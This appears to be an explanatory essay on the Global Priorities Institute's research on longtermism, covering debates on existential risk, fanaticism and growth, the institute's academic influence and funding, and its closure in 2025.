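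A defender of longtermism would reject the assumption that risk stays high. They could appeal to what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that humanity is in a short dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. He agrees that this could restore the enormous value of reducing risk, but only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. He doubts the usual reasons for expecting that. For example, settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in ten thousand. Thorstad leaves aside the idea that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting a single authority in charge of managing the risks, because he thinks the questions it raises are hard to address in one paper.

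His argument makes this work less valuable, but not worthless. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of AI work cuts the risk by one in 100,000. In the simple model, with a 20% risk and ten billion lives per century, the gain is 500,000 lives, or 0.05 per $100. That is twice the figure for bednets, but far below a trillion.

Uncertainty is also a problem for Thorstad, as it was for the sceptics Tarsney was answering. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an online reply, argues that his result requires near-certainty that risk will never fall close to zero. Thorstad's own formula supports this. If risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 160v. Someone who gives that scenario a 1% chance, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value the same action at about 1.7v, seventeen times the simple model's answer. To keep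 the value low, Thorstad needs strong evidence that the future won't become safe, but he mostly criticises arguments that it will.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Both Tarsney's result and the reply to Thorstad give weight to unlikely futures. The question of fanaticism is how unlikely a future can be and still deserve weight. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate it with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody.

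Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed why it is hard to defend a general policy of choosing a certain rescue over a tiny chance of saving far more lives, though most people would make that choice. Their argument starts with saving a thousand lives for certain, then compares this with a 99% chance of saving ten thousand, which looks better. Each further gamble multiplies the chance of success by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. Each step looks like an improvement, yet after about 2,750 steps the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the option before it, and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain rescue.

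One can avoid that conclusion by denying that "better than" is transitive, or by holding that at some step no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas call the second position timid. Greaves and MacAskill report that it leads to extreme caution in some cases and makes choices depend on parts of the world that those choices cannot affect.

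Hayden Wilkinson goes further and defends fanaticism. In *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing*, he writes that he knows of no philosopher who had explicitly defended it in print, and that even those who accept it tend to see it as an embarrassing consequence of expected value theory. In GPI's summary of the paper, Riley Harris gives the example of choosing whether to donate £1,500 to a charity that supplies mosquito nets or to one that hopes to simulate brains so that valuable life can continue indefinitely. The second project is probably physically impossible, but its expected value could still be higher.

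Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that refusing such gambles has worse implications than accepting them. Those who refuse must turn down some attractive trade-offs. They must either treat pairs of gambles with the same structure differently or let tiny differences in probability decide their choices. They often have to rank options in a way they know they would reverse if they learned more. Their choices may also depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. For example, a theory might stop counting extra value once the world's total reaches some ceiling. How far we are from that ceiling depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, so a donor choosing a charity today would need to find that out.

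These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has unappealing implications, but not that fanaticism is true. Christian Tarsney makes a similar distinction in a later paper, *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. He argues that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. But he acknowledges that arguing for even a weak form of fanaticism requires premises that are much more disputable.

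Longtermism may not need fanaticism when large sums are involved. Greaves and MacAskill point out that cyclists wear helmets on a 35-mile ride, when the risk of death is about one in a million. By their estimate, spending $1 billion on AI work has a greater than one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. The case is weaker for individual donors, because on the same estimate a gift of $10,000 cuts the risk by only one in ten billion, and few everyday precautions address risks that small.

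### Can economic growth make the future safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* gives a reason to expect the fall in risk that Thorstad doubts. In the 2020 version, which Thorstad describes in detail, workers and researchers produce either consumer goods or safety. Risk at any moment is proportional to C^ε / H^β, where C is consumer goods output, H is safety output, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects risk. Growth in consumption therefore raises risk at first.

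As people get richer, however, an extra purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose if humanity dies out, so a society that allocates its resources well will move more and more of them into safety. Aschenbrenner proves that, if consumption does not raise risk much faster than safety lowers it, risk can rise, peak and then fall towards zero quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. He calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve some economists proposed for pollution and income.

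The 2024 version, written with Philip Trammell, is about the effects of speeding up technology across the whole economy. Faster progress can raise the risk in the short run because dangerous technologies arrive sooner. But according to the abstract on the Global Priorities Institute's list, it can lower the total chance of a catastrophe, because society spends less time at each level of technology and gets rich enough to pay for safety sooner. Suppose one stage of technology carries a 0.2% risk of extinction each year. A society that takes a century to pass through it has about an 18% chance of dying out during that stage. If it moves twice as fast, the stage lasts fifty years and the chance falls to about 9.5%.

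In this example, faster progress reduces risk only because danger builds up with the time spent at each stage. If each invention instead carried a one-off risk when it was discovered, reaching it sooner would not make it any safer.

Thorstad considers the 2020 model among the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he has two main objections. The first is that longtermists worry mostly about engineered diseases and misaligned AI, which come more from new technology than from consumption. The second is that new safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. The 2024 version partly meets this objection by starting from risks that technology creates.

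His other objection is that the model assumes societies will spend the right amount on safety. Growth may make safety affordable, but governments would still have to choose to pay for it. Every country benefits when another pays to prevent extinction, so each has a reason to let others pay, and much of the benefit goes to people who cannot yet vote.

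## Did the series make longtermist questions an accepted academic subject?

Academics can accept longtermist questions as a subject without accepting the best-known longtermist thesis. If they do, scholars with no tie to GPI will cite and answer its papers, lecturers will teach them, and editors of reference works will want articles on the same questions. Departments will hire people who work on these questions, and other funders will pay for the research if the first one stops. By these tests, the series was more successful in philosophy than in economics, and it drew replies more readily than lasting support.

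The Global Priorities Institute did not measure most of this itself. In its report on 2020–21, it wrote that it had a reasonably clear idea of what it wanted to have helped achieve in fifty years, but the crude measures it used in the meantime did not include citations or influence on philanthropy.

### Citations and replies

No reliable citation count was found for the whole series, nor one that separates citations by GPI's own circle from those by everyone else. A weak figure for the best-known paper comes from Academic Influence's *Hilary Greaves*, a page of automatically compiled data. In July 2024 it listed 23 citations for *The case for strong longtermism*, 24 for Greaves's 2017 survey of population ethics, and 265 for her 2006 paper on how people should revise their beliefs. The 2006 paper had had fifteen more years to collect citations than *The case for strong longtermism*. The site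 gives no date for its counts, which may already have been out of date.

Replies to the papers are better evidence of acceptance. The paper on strong longtermism drew a reply from outside GPI within about fifteen months, while it was still a draft. In *Against longtermism*, posted on a personal website, Masrani (2020) attacked it as a philosophy of ignoring the effects of one's actions over the next 100 to 1,000 years. This shows that the draft had readers outside GPI, but a blog post is not a sign of academic acceptance.

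Journal publication is a stricter test of acceptance. At least twelve of the 50 philosophy papers published in journals have longtermism, the long-run future, extinction or existential risk in their titles. Ethics, Noûs and Philosophy & Public Affairs each published at least one of them. Three of the twelve have no author from GPI's staff: Emma Curran's paper on aggregation, Richard Pettigrew's *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, and a paper on economic inequality by Andreas Schmidt and Daan Juijn. But all three first appeared in GPI's own series, so their authors were already taking part in a discussion that GPI had organised.

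The rest of the published philosophy is less direct evidence, because philosophers worked on population ethics and decision theory long before 2018. Derek Parfit, after whom GPI named its annual philosophy lecture, did much to create population ethics in the 1970s and 1980s. A good paper on tiny probabilities might well have appeared in a leading journal without GPI.

At least five of the twelve papers, three by Thorstad and one each by Curran and Pettigrew, argue against some longtermist claim. Such criticism is to some extent a sign of acceptance, because editors have little reason to print a careful refutation of a view they think nobody needs to take seriously. But Thorstad's account of his rejections suggests that many editors and referees still thought that about longtermism, even though papers on it had appeared in leading journals.

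### Workshops, teaching and jobs

GPI held three workshops on global priorities research between December 2020 and June 2021. It reported that 61 economists and 118 philosophers from outside the institute took part, and that 48 of them gave talks. The pandemic forced all three workshops online, which GPI acknowledged made them cheaper and easier to attend. The attendance figures therefore show that many academics were curious, but they don't measure how many went on to do research in the area.

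Smaller programmes are better evidence on that. In the same year, 26 early-career researchers from outside GPI spent four weeks on a piece of research with advice from someone at the institute. Eight senior academics, four from each discipline, were remote visitors. Five of them were collaborating with GPI researchers or pursuing their own projects that closely fitted its agenda. GPI had held 20 workshops by the time it closed. Eva Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* (2023) that under Greaves, her predecessor, GPI "created and grew a community of academics in philosophy and economics".

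The only evidence on teaching is a remark by Philip Trammell in an online discussion of GPI's January 2022 report. He wrote that professors at Yale and the University of Michigan were offering whole courses on longtermism, drawing largely on GPI papers. He did not name the professors, and he had an obvious interest in the institute's success. Still, building a whole course around a subject is a bigger commitment than adding a paper to a reading list. It is unclear whether either course continued.

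Editors of reference works trusted GPI's authors, though mostly on neighbouring subjects. In 2024 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the field's standard online reference work, published an entry by Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill, *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. All three had worked at GPI, but the topic is much broader than the far future. The same year, Philosophy Compass published a survey of the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, a subject closer to longtermist concerns. Adam Bales of GPI wrote it with two philosophers from elsewhere.

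Some of GPI's philosophers moved on to ordinary university departments. Thorstad held a GPI fellowship from 2020 to 2023 and then became an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University (*CV Thorstad*). Tarsney is now at the University of Toronto Scarborough. Both also publish on other subjects, so their departments may have hired them for that work. Several years at GPI at least did not prevent them from getting academic jobs.

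### Why economists took up less of it

GPI was closer to philosophy than to economics from the start. It sat within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and planned to work closely with the Department of Economics, as the University of Oxford announced in *New Global Priorities Institute opens*. Almost twice as many philosophers as economists attended the 2020–21 workshops, but 38 percent of the economists gave a talk, compared with 21 percent of the philosophers.

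Economists published papers from the series in their discipline's best journals, but these were on population, discounting and conservation, which the discipline already studied. Of the five listed economics papers on existential or catastrophic risk, only one, on climate change, is in a journal (*Climatic Change*). Another is a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, and the remaining three include both versions of *Existential risk and growth*.

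The best counterexample, Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk*, is from outside the series. It appeared in 2024 in American Economic Review: Insights, a selective journal for short papers. Jones's ties to GPI may have encouraged his interest in the subject, but he was an eminent economist long before the institute existed.

In early 2022, Trammell did not expect to influence economics professors much because he was still a doctoral student, but he did expect a Coursera course to use his survey of economic growth under AI. The Annual Review of Economics later accepted a version of the survey, which is a better sign because the journal's purpose is to inform economists about work they ought to know.

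GPI also trained young economists through a predoctoral programme, which gave them research experience before they began a doctorate. The institute lists fourteen placements of alumni at universities including Stanford, Chicago (two), MIT and the London School of Economics (two). Leading departments evidently thought well of these people, but the placements don't show whether they now study longtermist questions.

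Vivalt was more hopeful. In late 2024 she described economics and psychology at GPI as "stubs", with most of the work GPI supported happening elsewhere. She said this showed that the field had matured. She could be right even though outsiders wrote a smaller share of the working papers in 2023 and 2024, since academics at other universities did not need to publish through GPI. But her claim is hard to check without knowing which outside projects she had in mind.

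### Who paid for the research

GPI opened with gifts from Luke Ding, Shamil Chandaria and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, according to the University of Oxford's *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018). The EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* gives the initial funding as £2 million from Open Philanthropy and £2 million pledged by two private philanthropists. Open Philanthropy later listed six grants to GPI, totalling $17.6 million.

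| Date | Grant | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3,112,969 | Five years of general support, with a top-up in 2019 |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | General support, to hire more early-career researchers |
| June 2021 | $3,333,997 | Four years of general support |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | Two years of general support |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Operating costs |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 | Operating costs, in two grants |
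| Total | $17,626,434 | |

Open Philanthropy's own descriptions of its grants show why critics might doubt GPI's independence. Its *Global Priorities Institute* (2018) placed the first grant under its interest in "supporting effective altruism". Its Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the size of the second. Open Philanthropy described the 2021 grant as part of its work to increase the number of people doing research on humanity's long-run future. The later grants came under global catastrophic risks, as first recorded in *Global Priorities Institute* (2022) by Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving. Good Ventures reports that the money in February 2023 and part of the October grants went through the Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

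Nick Beckstead investigated the 2018 and 2021 grants for Open Philanthropy and also co-wrote a paper on tiny probabilities with Teruji Thomas, which GPI listed in 2021. Noûs later accepted the paper through its own review, so Beckstead's two roles are no reason to doubt its quality. They do show how much the early field depended on a few people who knew each other.

Open Philanthropy's share of GPI's budget is unclear. In 2024 Vivalt told a forum user who had relied on the grants list that funding had never been as concentrated as it looked there, that GPI had other funders, and that a grant could pay for work many years ahead. But she named no other large donor, and the two private ones on record had supported GPI from the beginning.

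### Was GPI a cover for a movement?

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was open about its ties to effective altruism. In its report on 2020–21, it worried about becoming too "ivory-tower" and planned closer contact with leading figures in the movement to steer its research. It said that several of its main routes to influence depended on effective altruists and that the movement was important for its hiring. It also shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

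Hostile critics regard the whole effective altruism movement as corrupt. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher who once thought better of the movement, calls it a dangerous cult. Torres accuses its leaders of preaching modesty while enjoying luxury, and of helping Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur now in prison for fraud, to gain wealth and power. Someone who accepts these charges about money and conduct could also say that an Oxford institute gave the movement a respectability it did not deserve.

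After GPI closed, the forum user barkbellowroar stressed in *barkbellowroar's quick takes* the institute's importance in making effective altruism a legitimate area of academic research.

But "cover" does not describe the papers well. Journals with no connection to GPI accepted about two thirds of the papers listed up to 2023. GPI also employed Thorstad, one of longtermism's most persistent critics, for three years. While still a fellow there, he started a blog about the views and practices in effective altruism that he disliked, and he wrote in *Blog update* (2023) that he wanted to bring about change inside and outside the movement. GPI would have had little reason to keep him on if it existed only to make longtermism look respectable.

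The objection is stronger when it concerns the choice of questions. Donors decided that the subject deserved fifteen full-time researchers, the number GPI had by January 2022, while referees judged only whether each paper was good. So it matters whether universities or other funders would support the same work without those donors.

### The effect of MacAskill's book

MacAskill's popular book *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022 and brought longtermism far more publicity than any working paper could. Torres claims that wealthy backers gave MacAskill a budget of $10 million to promote it, while barkbellowroar calculated a figure of £1.6 million from the Effective Ventures Foundation's accounts. The two figures are compatible because Torres's is a ceiling and the accounts end in June 2022, before the book went on sale.

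The book cannot explain interest that came before it. The large workshops took place in 2020 and 2021, Trammell mentioned the courses at Yale and Michigan months before the book came out, and outsiders had eight papers in the series in 2021. Outsiders' share of new papers fell after 2022. The book may well have encouraged later replies in journals, but articles take so long to appear that dates alone cannot separate its influence from that of the working papers.

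### After the closure

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) gave no public reason for closing. On its final page, it says only that it closed at the end of July 2025 and that interested researchers will continue many threads of its work. In late 2024, Vivalt had announced that she was resigning for personal reasons and that Bales would serve as acting director. In the same message, she said that funding was harder to get than before, but denied that this was why GPI had decided to run its summer fellowship less often. She explained that the fellowship took up a lot of researchers' time and that most of the benefit came from a few participants.

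The grant record is consistent with a shortage of money but doesn't prove there was one. Open Philanthropy listed no grants to GPI after October 2023, and its four-year grant of June 2021 would have ended shortly before the institute closed.

The Future of Humanity Institute, another Oxford institute, did explain why it closed in April 2024. It had studied existential risk since 2005, and it blamed "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy. It said the faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, as 404 Media reported in *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*. GPI belonged to the same faculty but took on new philosophers in August 2021, October 2021 and January 2022, so the freeze cannot have covered it. There is no record of whether the faculty's attitude to GPI changed later.

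Some of the work has moved to the London School of Economics (LSE), where Andreas Mogensen, who wrote more of the working papers than anyone else, now leads a Global Priorities Research Group. LSE describes the group's subject as ethical prioritisation, meaning how individuals and institutions should decide where to put their resources.

LSE's *2 x Research Officers* (2026) advertised two postdoctoral posts in the group, each funded for four years and ideally starting in September 2027. The researchers must spend at least half their time on the group's agenda, which they will help to set. Work on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI is "desirable but not essential". The group is much smaller than GPI was and, so far, is recruiting mainly philosophers. LSE does not name the funder in the advertisement, so it is not yet clear whether the research has found support beyond its original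 donors.

The group will hold its first workshop at LSE on 16 and 17 December 2026. PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists eight speakers, at least six of whom have a previous connection to GPI. Greaves and Tarsney worked there, Harry Lloyd wrote for the series, and Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have each co-written a paper with a GPI staff member. The planned topics include advanced AI and how to weigh effects on different kinds of minds. Neither the programme nor the job advertisement mentions longtermism.
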